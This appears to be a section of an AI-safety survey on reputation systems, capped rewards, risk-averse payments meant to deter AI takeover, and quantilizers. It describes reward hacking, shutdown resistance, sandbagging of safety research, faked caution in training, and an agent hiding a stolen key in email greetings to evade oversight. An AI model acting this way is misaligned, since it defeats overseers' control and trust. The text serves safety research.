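The protocol doesn't need to identify the honest users. If they were doing much worse than they could, they would have gained a lot by dealing more with each other and less with everyone else. But the learning algorithm guarantees that no fixed change of this kind would have done much better than the changes it made, so the honest users can't be doing much worse than they could. This reasoning applies to every group that follows the protocol, including groups with incompatible tastes. Christiano (2016), in the conference version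 of the same title, notes that it holds even when most users are malicious.

The guarantee limits the honest users' regret, meaning how much less they gain than if they had dealt only with each other. If a user can gain or lose at most one unit per deal, each dishonest user adds at most on the order of *k*^(2/3) units to the total regret over *k* interactions per user. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 22 units after 100 interactions, 100 after 1,000 and 10,000 after a million.

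### Why slow growth is not a hard cap

The average loss per interaction falls from 0.22 units after 100 interactions to 0.01 after a million, which is good for a marketplace that cares about its average results. But the limit on the total keeps rising, and it will exceed any budget the owner chooses if the system runs for long enough. The guarantee also holds only in expectation, because the protocol makes some choices at random.

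Part of the growth comes from the fact that the protocol never cuts anyone off completely. In a run of *k* interactions per user, it keeps the chance that a proposed deal goes ahead at or above roughly *k*^(−1/3). With 1,000 interactions, that minimum is 10%, so even an obvious cheat gets about 100 deals. Christiano needed the minimum because the proof doesn't work if the probabilities change too quickly.

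A better protocol could reduce the growth but not eliminate it. Christiano proved that no protocol can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of *k* per user, again because cheating can look like bad luck. After 100 deals that each gain or lose one unit at random, a typical user will be about ten units ahead or behind, so a cheat who takes less than that is hard to detect. Christiano thought the protocol could probably be improved to match this limit, but his 2017 dissertation still had the larger exponent for this problem. He estimated that the favour-trading guarantee becomes useful only after tens of thousands of interactions per user, and that closing the gap, together with a related improvement, could cut this to hundreds.

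Extra regret is lower in easier problems, though it still grows. Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, considers users who learn after each decision how every available option would have turned out. The extra regret per user grows as the square root of *k* in this case, and information about friendships can reduce it further. By the dissertation's rough formula, the extra regret after 100 decisions is about seven units per user if half of all accounts are manipulative, and about one unit if only 1% of honest users' friendships are with manipulative accounts.

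Regret is also a broader measure than damage, because it includes good deals that honest users missed. A marketplace that blocked every deal would have no damage from cheats but high regret. Resnick and Sami treat damage and wasted information separately, as *c* and log(*n*/*c*) respectively, and neither grows with the number of items.

Fake identities make the comparison worse for Christiano's protocol. Under its bound, one dishonest account with 1,000 interactions can do up to about 100 units of damage, while ten accounts with 100 interactions each can do up to about 215 in total, so a cheater gains by switching to new accounts. Christiano says the bounds are "not tight enough to discourage such an attack". He suggests that each user could pay a deposit large enough to cover the worst outcome of the next deal and get it back if the deal goes well. This resembles the deposit that keeps prediction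 market traders from walking away from their losses. It would be much closer to a hard cap, but honest newcomers would need money to take part.

A fixed cap might be possible without deposits when the harm is unmistakable. If a user physically attacks someone, for instance, the community doesn't need a long record to rule out bad luck. Christiano hoped for a bound that would count such an offence about once per dishonest user, however long the system ran, but left the question open.

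### Pooling the judgments of AI systems

Developers also use reputation to combine answers from several AI agents. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents that answer the same question, debate it and then vote. If votes depend only on past performance, three malicious agents with excellent records can outvote seven honest ones on a simple geometry problem, so the system also checks each new answer for errors and signs of manipulation before setting its weight.

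On a set of mathematics problems, the system answered 66.75% correctly without an attack and an average of 61.95% under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative under attack. Some of the attacking agents behaved well until they had built up a reputation. These averages are encouraging, but they come from a chosen set of attacks and don't show the most harm a new attack could do.

Zhang and colleagues also limit the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model. Copies of one model are a little like fake identities, because they tend to make the same mistakes and one attacker may control them all. Suppose a developer pools the ratings of 1,000 agents that run on ten models. If the developer gave each model a single balance under the Influence Limiter, *n* could be set at 10 instead of 1,000. An honest model in the earlier example would then reach full influence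 after 11 useful ratings instead of 33. However, the developer would have to know which agents were copies, and an attacker would have a strong reason to hide this.

How raters earn their reputations also matters. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), AI models compete in pairs while other models score their answers from 1 to 10, and scores from judges with higher reputations count for more. A model's reputation depends on the scores its own answers receive, not on how accurately it judges others, so a model that answers well but judges dishonestly could keep its influence. With a tenth of the total weight, it could shift each average score by up to 0.9 points in every contest it judged, with no limit on the total shift across contests.

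The Influence Limiter avoids this by checking each rating against the target's own verdict, but this works only if the verdict is right. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether agents had written working code. Although it had a reference solution and a set of tests, it often accepted code that didn't work, and agents gained credibility for wrong answers. With such a judge, the Influence Limiter would cap how far raters could pull predictions away from the judge's opinion, but an agent could keep gaining influence by writing broken code that looked convincing.

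## Capped rewards and bounded utility

A budget limits what an AI system can do. A designer can also try to limit how much the system can gain, so that stealing money or seizing a factory isn't worth the risk. The term "capped reward" covers several versions of this idea.

A *reward ceiling* limits the score a system can receive at each step of its training. A *bounded goal*, such as making one paperclip, can be fully achieved with a finite amount of something, after which more adds nothing. Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome, and a *bounded utility function* never exceeds a fixed maximum. An agent with a bounded utility function for money always prefers more money to less, but each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

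All three designs are meant to shape the system's goals. They give weaker protection than a gate with a budget, because the gate works whatever those goals are, but they might still help where nobody can build a gate.

### Ceilings on reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that capping reward may sometimes be enough to deter a system from strategies that have a tiny chance of an enormous reward. For example, a sound plan might earn 10 units of reward for certain, while a reckless one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning a million. The reckless plan averages 1,000, so a system that maximises average reward chooses it. If the total reward can't exceed 20, the reckless plan averages only 0.02, and the system chooses the sound plan.

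The paper adds that the cap may have to apply to total reward, not reward per step. A per-step ceiling doesn't cap the total unless the run has a fixed length or later rewards are discounted. For example, if each step's reward is at most 1 and counts for 99% as much as the previous step's, the total is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. As with discounted harm, this caps only the discounted total.

A cap on each step's reward also leaves the system a reason to avoid being switched off. With the same discount, a system that expects its owner to switch it off after 50 steps can earn at most 39.5, but it could earn up to 100 by preventing the shutdown. If the total were capped at 30, the system could reach the cap in 36 steps, before the shutdown, and would gain nothing by resisting.

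Neither kind of ceiling helps if the system can earn the maximum by cheating. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot closes its eyes so that it sees no dirt, which earns it the maximum however low the ceiling is.

### An AI that wants one paperclip

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its goal gives it credit for every one. Suppose its goal is instead to make exactly one paperclip, and it controls a machine that succeeds 99.9% of the time. The AI could make a billion paperclips by seizing the whole factory, but it would get no credit for the extra ones and might be caught and switched off before making any. If seizing the factory has a 95% chance of working, the AI's expected score is 0.95 for seizing it and 0.999 for starting the machine. An AI that valued every paperclip equally would have an expected score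 of 950 million for seizing the factory.

*Superintelligence 12*, an online discussion of a chapter in Bostrom's book, gives the main objection, using an AI whose goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the AI seems to have made ten, its goal favors checking again over stopping, because its camera might be faulty or its memory false, and another check can always make it a little more certain. The same applies to the AI whose goal is one paperclip. After the machine stops, the AI might be 99.9% sure of success. Better sensors or a spare factory might raise this to 99.99%, and nothing in its goal counts against pursuing even that tiny improvement.

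The AI also has less to lose once the paperclip exists. Before then, a failed attempt to seize the factory could stop the AI from achieving its goal. Afterwards, shutting it down wouldn't destroy the paperclip, so the threat of shutdown may no longer deter it.

One reply is to subtract resource use from the AI's score. If each dollar it uses lowers its score by 0.001 of the maximum, an AI that is already 99.9% sure it has succeeded has no reason to spend more than $1 on greater certainty. But the deduction has to cover every resource, including those the AI steals or persuades other people to use. Setting charges for a damage budget raises the same difficulty.

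A deadline may help more. If the goal is to make a paperclip by five o'clock, nothing the AI does after five can change whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep gathering resources unless it suspects its clock is wrong. A one-hour deadline also rules out plans that need a year of preparation, as well as useful long projects.

The designer could also tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. Starting the machine meets this standard, so the AI can stop there. But seizing the factory might also meet it, and the standard gives the AI no reason to prefer the harmless plan. The designer needs another rule for choosing between acceptable plans, such as preferring the one closest to what a person would ordinarily do.

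### Whether language models behave this way

The objection assumes an AI that uses its full abilities to pursue its goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how fully models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI used their abilities towards a given goal, and found that most did not use them fully. Models like these would probably stop checking long before they used up a factory. This is only modestly reassuring, because developers are trying to make models more persistent. The accounting agent that made 15,000 paid calls also had a finite task, but it kept going because it had failed, not to make success more certain.

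Developers can also have a model use "good enough" standards when it chooses an answer. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that maximises one quality of an answer and only requires the others to reach a threshold. The paper does not settle whether this stops a model from exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored. The main quality still has no upper limit, so a model using this method doesn't have a bounded goal. Neither study tested the objection more directly by giving a model a finished task and spare resources to see whether it would stop.

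### The price of cooperation

The AI with one paperclip is dangerous partly because it has nothing to lose. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes paying AI systems so that they have something to lose, and training them so that a small payment is enough. Forethought, the research organisation that published it, presents the plan as a backup in case an AI turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend.

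Suppose such an AI believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the world if it rebels. If it cooperates, it believes there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay what they promised. An AI that valued every dollar equally would cooperate only if they offered it more than 98% of everything it could gain by taking over. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to approximate this utility function:

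u(*w*) = 1 − exp(−α*w*)

Here *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α determines how quickly its utility levels off. With α = 0.01, the first $100 raises the AI's utility from 0 to 0.63 and the next $100 raises it to 0.86, but no amount of money can raise it above 1. This AI prefers $40 for certain to a coin flip for $100, because $40 gives it a utility of 0.330 and the coin flip gives it an average of 0.316.

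A failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, and a successful one gives it a utility of almost 1, so rebelling is worth about 0.5. An offer of *x* dollars for cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01*x*)). The AI cooperates if this is more than 0.5:

1. 1 − exp(−0.01*x*) > 0.5/0.51
2. exp(−0.01*x*) < 0.01/0.51 = 1/51
3. *x* > 100 × ln 51 = 393.18

Forethought rounds this up to $394. The necessary offer hardly depends on the value of a successful rebellion. If that value were only $1,000, the offer would still have to be $392.95.

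In general, if the AI puts the chance of payment at *p* and the chance of a successful rebellion at *q*, the offer must exceed (1/α) × ln(*p*/(*p* − *q*)). An AI with α = 0.000001 is much less averse to risk and is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a coin flip for $2,001. In the original example, this AI requires 1,000,000 × ln 51, or about $3.93 million. Forethought gives $3.94 million, which is 10,000 times its rounded $394.

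| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Offer needed, α = 0.01 | Offer needed, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $81 | $0.81 million |
| 50% | 51% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 | $6.22 million |
| 98% | 99% | $460 | $4.60 million |
| 99% | 98% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

The developer can pay these amounts as wages. If the AI discounts future money by 10% a year, $394 now is worth about as much to it as 10 cents a day indefinitely, and $3.94 million about as much as $1,000 a day. Forethought recommends paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum where that is cheap, in case developers have misjudged the AI's attitude to risk or how much it trusts them.

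### What the payment caps

The utility function caps how much utility the AI can gain from misconduct. With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of owning the universe is worth no more to the AI than a guaranteed $69.31. For given values of *p* and *q*, this also caps how much the developer must offer, however much the AI could seize.

Capping an AI's reward doesn't cap the damage it can do. If the AI rebels despite the reward, because its training failed or it thinks it will probably win, it can do as much harm as any other AI with the same abilities. Even the limit on the reward holds only under several assumptions.

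The plan works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the forum LessWrong, Thornley calculates that a salary worth $800 gives the AI a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it were more than 99.97% sure of winning. This assumes the AI is certain of its salary. If it sees a 1% chance that the developer will break its promise, it would rebel if it were more than about 99% sure of winning. Forethought accepts that the plan won't work on an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of victory. It hopes developers can first make deals with less powerful AIs, which could reveal that their goals are misaligned and help make later systems safe.

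The AI must also have future payments at stake. With this utility function, its attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much money it already has, so it doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. But this also means that no amount of money satisfies it. If a failed rebellion can't take away the money the AI has already received, past payments don't deter it, and the developer has to keep offering new ones.

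A developer running many copies of the same AI has to pay every copy if each cares only about its own money, but only one if the copies care about one another's money as much as their own. Paying a million copies 10 cents a day each would total $100,000 a day, which a large company could afford, but paying them $1,000 a day each would total $1 billion a day. Forethought points out that a day's work by a highly capable AI could be worth much more than $1,000, and that developers could defer some of the pay or run fewer copies.

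Making the AI even more averse to risk would reduce the cost but encourage small thefts. Forethought compares a 51% chance of a $394 payment with a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers the payment. By the same formula, if α is above about 0.072, it prefers to steal the $10. Even with α = 0.01, the AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing anything over about $70. Raising the promised payment would barely help, because the AI's utility from $394 is already close to the maximum. Making the payment more certain would help more. An AI that was 99% sure of receiving $394 would have no reason to prefer an equally safe theft of a smaller amount.

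The utility function also has no lower limit. With α = 0.01, losing $2,000 gives the AI a utility of about −485 million, so it would turn down a gamble with a 1 in 100 million chance of that loss, even if it would otherwise gain the universe. A commenter on LessWrong argues that outsiders could exploit this by threatening the AI instead of bribing it. Thornley replies that the AI would usually find its developers' threats and promises more credible, because they can watch what it does and have a record of keeping their word. The AI would also have to consider that the threat might be a test. Thornley's reply seems plausible while the developers remain firmly in control, but an outsider with good access to the AI could weaken their advantage.

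### Whether such an AI would be useful

An AI that always chose the safest option for its users would be a poor investor or scientist. Forethought argues that the AI needs to be risk-averse only with its own money. Hedge funds already employ traders who are cautious with their personal wealth, and design bonuses that encourage them to take reasonable risks with the fund's money. A developer could pay an AI in a similar way.

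The AI may also work just as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its first. Its utility function describes which gambles it prefers, not how much effort it will make. People often work less as they get richer because they value leisure, but an AI might not value leisure.

Payment might make a misaligned AI more useful. It may otherwise do poor safety research on purpose, because good research would make a later rebellion harder. Suppose a piece of research would reduce its chance of taking over from 50% to 49%, and it would keep its pay if a rebellion failed. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand almost 2% of the universe as payment for the research. An AI with α = 0.01 would accept about $2, because its expected utility, 0.49 + 0.51 × u(*x*), reaches 0.5 when *x* is about 1.98.

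This works best when the developer can tell good research from bad. The LessWrong discussion includes an objection about research that nobody can yet evaluate. An AI paid whenever people like its plan has a reason to write one that sounds good, even if it would lead to disaster. Thornley proposes a regular wage for following instructions, plus a bonus once people can judge the research properly. If that takes five years and the AI discounts money by 10% a year, the $394 offer rises to about $633. But the AI has to believe that people will still be in charge in five years, will judge the work correctly and will pay.

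Forethought also warns against combining this attitude to risk with the sole goal of maximising human welfare. An AI with both might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because of a tiny increase in the chance of disaster. An AI that mainly wants to follow instructions and respect firm rules should cause fewer such problems.

### Training an AI to avoid risk

Forethought suggests familiar methods, such as describing the desired attitude in the document that sets out an AI's character, or training the AI on hypothetical choices. It also proposes offering the AI real gambles during training and letting it spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.

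An AI's choices in small gambles are weak evidence of how it would behave when the stakes are high. With α = 0.01, an AI should choose a coin flip for $10 over $4 for certain, but it should choose $40 for certain over a coin flip for $100. Many other attitudes to risk would lead to the same choices in both cases, but to very different choices about whether to take over the world.

In another proposal, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, the developer pays the AI during its ordinary training so that its utility from money rises linearly with its reward. If its utility starts at zero and rises by 0.01 for each unit of reward, it should have received $69 after earning 50 units, $230 after 90 and $461 after 99. At 100 units, the payment would have to be infinite. The developer must therefore cap the AI's accumulated wealth as well as its reward per step. The method also can't teach an attitude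 to risk if a task has only two possible rewards, because every AI then tries to maximise its chance of the higher one. Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success in such tasks.

There is already some evidence that simpler training partly works. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on choices with astronomically large prizes. Before training, it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", about 2% of the time. It did so about 70% of the time after training on worked answers, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers adjusted its internal activity while it ran.

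The change is large, but a backup that fails 30% of the time isn't reliable. If the failures were independent, a model facing ten such choices would cooperate in all ten only about 3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a failsafe.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a different approach on four larger models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Google's Gemma family. They wrote descriptions of a cautious character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse", and trained each model to behave as if it always had the description in front of it. One test question offers a model with $70,000 in the bank a choice between two gambles:

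- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000

The target utility function favours the first gamble, although the second is worth about $665,000 more on average. The developer is asking the AI to give up roughly that amount for safety, at least when it gambles with its own money.

After training, the Gemma models were about as cautious as when they were shown the description, while the Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the question format, however, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles. For the Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well or better. General ability hardly changed in any of the four models, whose scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within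 1.5 percentage points of the original.

The training also had some worrying effects. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of caution, and too much caution makes small thefts attractive. All four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards, which could undermine the plan to pay for research years later. If an AI discounted money by 50% a year instead of 10%, the $633 bonus would have to be almost $3,000.

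Both studies used hypothetical money and models far smaller than the most capable ones. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that most of the models it tested kept a similar attitude to risk across very different tasks, which is some evidence that a model's caution will carry over to new situations. But it measured attitudes the models already had, and an attitude added by training may be less stable. A model that understood its situation could also pretend to be cautious during training.

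In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asks why developers who could give an AI a reliable attitude to risk couldn't simply give it good goals. Forethought argues that caution is easier to instill, because a developer can calculate the right choice in a gamble but may find it very hard to judge whether a million lines of code follow the user's instructions. It also argues that the approach can work even if the AI's other goals are wrong, as long as the AI pursues them cautiously. This is a reasonable argument for trying, though experiments so far show that even caution is hard to instill consistently.

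### Losing the warning signs

A reckless AI might try to take over too early and fail, which would alert people to the danger. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks whether cautious AIs would give no such warning and rebel only when nobody could stop them. MacAskill replies that an AI could instead reveal its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would provide a similar warning without the damage.

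On LessWrong, another critic argues that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated evidence from a deal made in a laboratory. Thornley answers that anyone with access to the AI could run a simple test by giving it some money, promising that it will face no consequences, and instructing it to donate the money to a particular charity. A misaligned AI that believed the promise would spend the money on its own goals instead. In reply to a similar question about *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thornley explains that the AI would gain nothing by pretending to be misaligned, because it would already have the money.

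Thornley also points out that waiting for a failed takeover is dangerous. On one set of illustrative figures, an AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 1%, so anyone relying on the attempt as a warning would accept at least a 1% risk of losing control for good. The critic agrees that cautious AIs would probably be better overall but still expects deals to provide much weaker evidence. The critic also worries that training might produce an AI too cautious to accept any deal. Such an AI would neither attempt an early takeover nor reveal its goals, so its developers would get neither warning.

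## Quantilizers and limits on departing from ordinary behaviour

An AI that may accept any plan with a 99% chance of making a paperclip still needs a way to choose among the plans that qualify. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design she calls a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the better plans that a person might ordinarily come up with. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the design with the example of an AI told to win money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't mention market crashes. An AI that looks for the most profitable strategy might find one that causes a crash. A quantilizer could choose among strategies that human traders are likely to use, hardly any of which would crash the market.

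The design needs a stated goal, a fraction *q*, and a base distribution, which is the range of actions a trusted person or policy would take, with their probabilities. A *q*-quantilizer then works as follows:

1. It ranks the actions by how well they should achieve the goal.
2. It keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of *q* under the base distribution.
3. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

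With *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer picks from the best 10% of ordinary behaviour. With *q* = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it picks the best action the base distribution contains.

### At most 1/*q* times the harm

Let D(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and Q(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The kept actions have a total probability of *q* under the base distribution, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by *q* to make the total 1. An action on the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, and all other actions get zero. Therefore, Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q* for every action.

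Let *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 be the harm from action *a*. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) over all actions. Each term is at most 1/*q* times D(*a*)*c*(*a*), so the total is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of the base distribution. The designer doesn't have to know what *c* is, so the bound covers kinds of harm that nobody thought to list.

Suppose the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $1. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can raise the chance to at most one in 10,000 and the expected loss to at most $100. The chance and expected loss reach these limits only if the ruinous action ranks in the top 1%. The bound limits only the expected loss, so a single run can still lose the whole $1 million.

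Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better at the stated goal. The limit has to hold for every possible kind of harm, including harm that comes entirely from one action, so no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely. A designer therefore does best by making the top-ranked actions as likely as this cap allows and dropping the rest.

The bound is useful only when success is much more common than disaster. Suppose people solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts and cause a disaster once in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 can solve it almost every time, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. If people solved it only once in a million attempts, *q* would have to be a thousand times smaller, and the bound on the chance of disaster would rise to 100%.

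### Repeated choices

If the quantilizer in the first example handles 10,000 separate tasks, its expected total loss can reach $1 million. The chance of at least one $1 million loss can reach 63%, compared with about 1% for the base distribution. The expected total loss is still at most 100 times that of the base distribution, but it can grow without limit as the number of tasks increases.

The guarantee weakens much faster when harm depends on a combination of actions. If the quantilizer makes a new draw at each of *T* steps, each draw can make the chosen action 1/*q* times as likely, so a particular sequence can become (1/*q*)^*T* times as likely. Suppose a harmful sequence of three actions has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution. Three draws with *q* = 0.01 can raise that to one in 1,000. For an equally rare sequence of five actions, the factor is ten billion, so the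 bound is useless because it exceeds a probability of 1.

Even a much larger *q* is risky over many steps. Suppose an agent opens each email with either "Hi" or "Hello", which people use equally often, and *q* is 0.5. The agent can at most double the probability of either greeting, but that is enough for it to always choose the one it ranks higher. Over 256 emails, it could send an accomplice a stolen 256-bit encryption key by encoding one bit in each greeting. Ordinary correspondence would produce that exact sequence with a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

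Quantilizing the whole plan at once avoids this problem. With *q* = 0.01, the one-in-a-billion sequence has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of being chosen, however many actions it contains. But this allows less improvement per step. Dividing a factor of 100 evenly among ten steps gives each step *q* = 0.63, so the system can rule out only the worst 37% of ordinary actions each time. A fixed plan also can't respond to surprises. To handle them, the designer would have to rank complete policies, which specify what to do in every situation and are much harder to sample and compare.

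One compromise is to keep a running total of how far the system has departed from ordinary behaviour. Suppose it may depart by a total factor of 100. If it uses *q* = 0.1 at one step, a factor of 10 remains. If it does so again, the allowance is used up, and it must follow the base distribution from then on. The factors in any run multiply to at most 100, so no sequence of actions becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. The system can save its departures for the decisions that matter most.

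### Limiting average divergence

*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes a similar budget with a different measure. A powerful, untrusted model runs beside a weaker, trusted one believed to be harmless, and software combines their probabilities for each token. The combined model may depart from the trusted one until it uses up a fixed budget, and then it continues as the trusted model would.

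The budget limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its old one. Expected divergences add up over successive steps, so a designer can set one total for a long task. That total also limits the divergence in effects on the world, because anything that depends only on the output can diverge no more than the output does.

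This is a much weaker limit than a quantilizer's, because it caps an average of logarithms, which lets a rare action become common. With natural logarithms, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a divergence of about 4.6 and can raise a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to one in 10,000. Another system with the same divergence could raise it to about 38%. In the $1 million example, that is an expected loss of $380,000, compared with $100 for the quantilizer. The proposal describes its bounds on catastrophe as very weak.

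Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) give a more extreme case. They searched for text that would get an unusually high score from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. A version of the chatbot Llama 2 had roughly a 1 in 10⁵⁸² chance of producing the highest-scoring text they found. A system that produced this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2 would have a KL divergence from Llama 2 of only 13.35. If no output could become more than e^13.35 (about 630,000) times as likely, the text would remain practically impossible.

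The paper also proves that a tiny divergence can allow an enormous score with no real improvement. This happens when a model's score has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose a mistake in the scoring gives a few outputs a million points each. A system that produces one of them once in 100,000 tries gains ten points on average while hardly changing its behaviour. If the mistaken scores are higher and the system produces those outputs less often, the average can rise further while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

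Bounding the score prevents this. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed, so the problem may not affect such models yet, though they warn that future ones could differ. They also prove a similar result for a system that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the chosen actions become no better on average than ordinary ones as the threshold rises. Making *q* very small could therefore use up the safety margin without any gain.

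A commenter on the KL proposal suggests a simpler restriction: allow only the trusted model's most likely actions, up to a total probability of 98%. This would be a hard cap if every harmful action fell in the excluded 2%. But if the trusted model has 100 equally likely options and one is harmful, the harmful one may well be among the 98 allowed. A series of individually harmless tokens can also form harmful text.

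### When the guarantee disappears

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examines what happens when the stated goal leaves out benefits as well as harms. An action's true value is its score on the stated goal plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the hidden part averages at least −*k* under the base distribution.

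If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer loses at most *k*/*q* on average through hidden harm, as in Taylor's result. If the hidden part can be as high as *c*, the limit rises to *k*/*q* + *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With *k* = $1 and *q* = 0.01, allowing hidden benefits of up to $10 raises the limit from $100 to $1,090. The limit rises because a $10 benefit from each of 99% of ordinary actions could mask a $1,090 loss from each of the other 1%, and the quantilizer might pick only from that 1%.

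If hidden benefits have no limit, the possible loss has no limit either. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions do $1 million of hidden harm and another 1% do $1 million of hidden good. These effects average to zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could pick only the harmful actions and lose $1 million every time. The same argument works with any larger sum. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

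Many ordinary actions have large effects that nobody can foresee. MIRI lists actions with very high or very low value as one case where quantilizers do badly.

Carey's theorems also cover the case where hidden harm has a known maximum but hidden benefits don't. The best guarantee then comes from either pure maximising or pure imitation, rather than from a quantilizer in between. Suppose the best action scores $1,000 on the stated goal, ordinary actions average $200, and *k* is $1. If hidden harm can't exceed $500, maximising guarantees at least $500, while imitation guarantees an average of $199. If hidden harm can reach $900, maximising guarantees $100, so imitation is better.

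### Carey's experiments

Carey then tested quantilizers on three computer games, each with a stated goal that differed from what the designer really wanted.

| Game | Stated goal | What the designer wanted | Recorded demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Keep the car far to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Lean the robot forward | Move forward without falling | 3,835 |
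| Video Pinball | Score points | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey trained each quantilizer to imitate only the demonstrations that scored best on the stated goal, and compared it with a program that imitated all the demonstrations and one that used reinforcement learning to maximise the stated goal. The maximisers cheated in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball so that it could bounce indefinitely.

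The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the designer's real goal in every game. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, while those with a larger *q* did about the same as imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Video Pinball was the only game that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, because the hidden part could only lower the score. The theorem assumes that the system can draw from the base distribution exactly, but Carey's programs had to learn it from a limited number of recordings, and the best 1% of 380 games is only about four. The disappointing result in Video Pinball therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. In 2019 there was good evidence that a quantilizer could avoid some of a maximiser's mistakes, but little evidence that it was worth using instead of an imitator.

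### Is the base distribution safe?

A quantilizer multiplies the risk already in its base distribution, so the $100 limit in the first example depends on the one-in-a-million figure being right. Confirming a chance that small with 95% confidence would take about three million trials without a disaster. A program that imitates people may also make mistakes that people don't. If it has a one-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous malfunction, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can raise that to 1%.

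*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers using a language model as the base distribution by asking it to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. But the model might instead write as someone who only believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person, or drawing many answers and keeping the best, makes the output more useful but moves it further from ordinary behaviour. At the extreme, the model might write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to about the same extent that it is more powerful.

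One reply in the discussion is that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that search for the best action without any model of ordinary behaviour, when the base distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection. On this view, they were never meant to make language models safer. The reply seems right, but it limits the design to tasks that people already do fairly well. Taylor's paper also describes a "targeted-impact" version, which restricts the system's effects in one domain and is meant to get more of the benefit of maximising without a proportional rise in harm. Jermyn couldn't see how this version escaped the trade-off between benefit and harm.

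Carey pointed out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a language model can be seen as a quantilizer whose *q* is the chance that a person would write the prompt. If one text in a billion contains a given prompt, a continuation can be up to a billion times as common after that prompt as in text generally. Evidence that ordinary text is mostly harmless therefore gives very little assurance about the answer to an unusual prompt.

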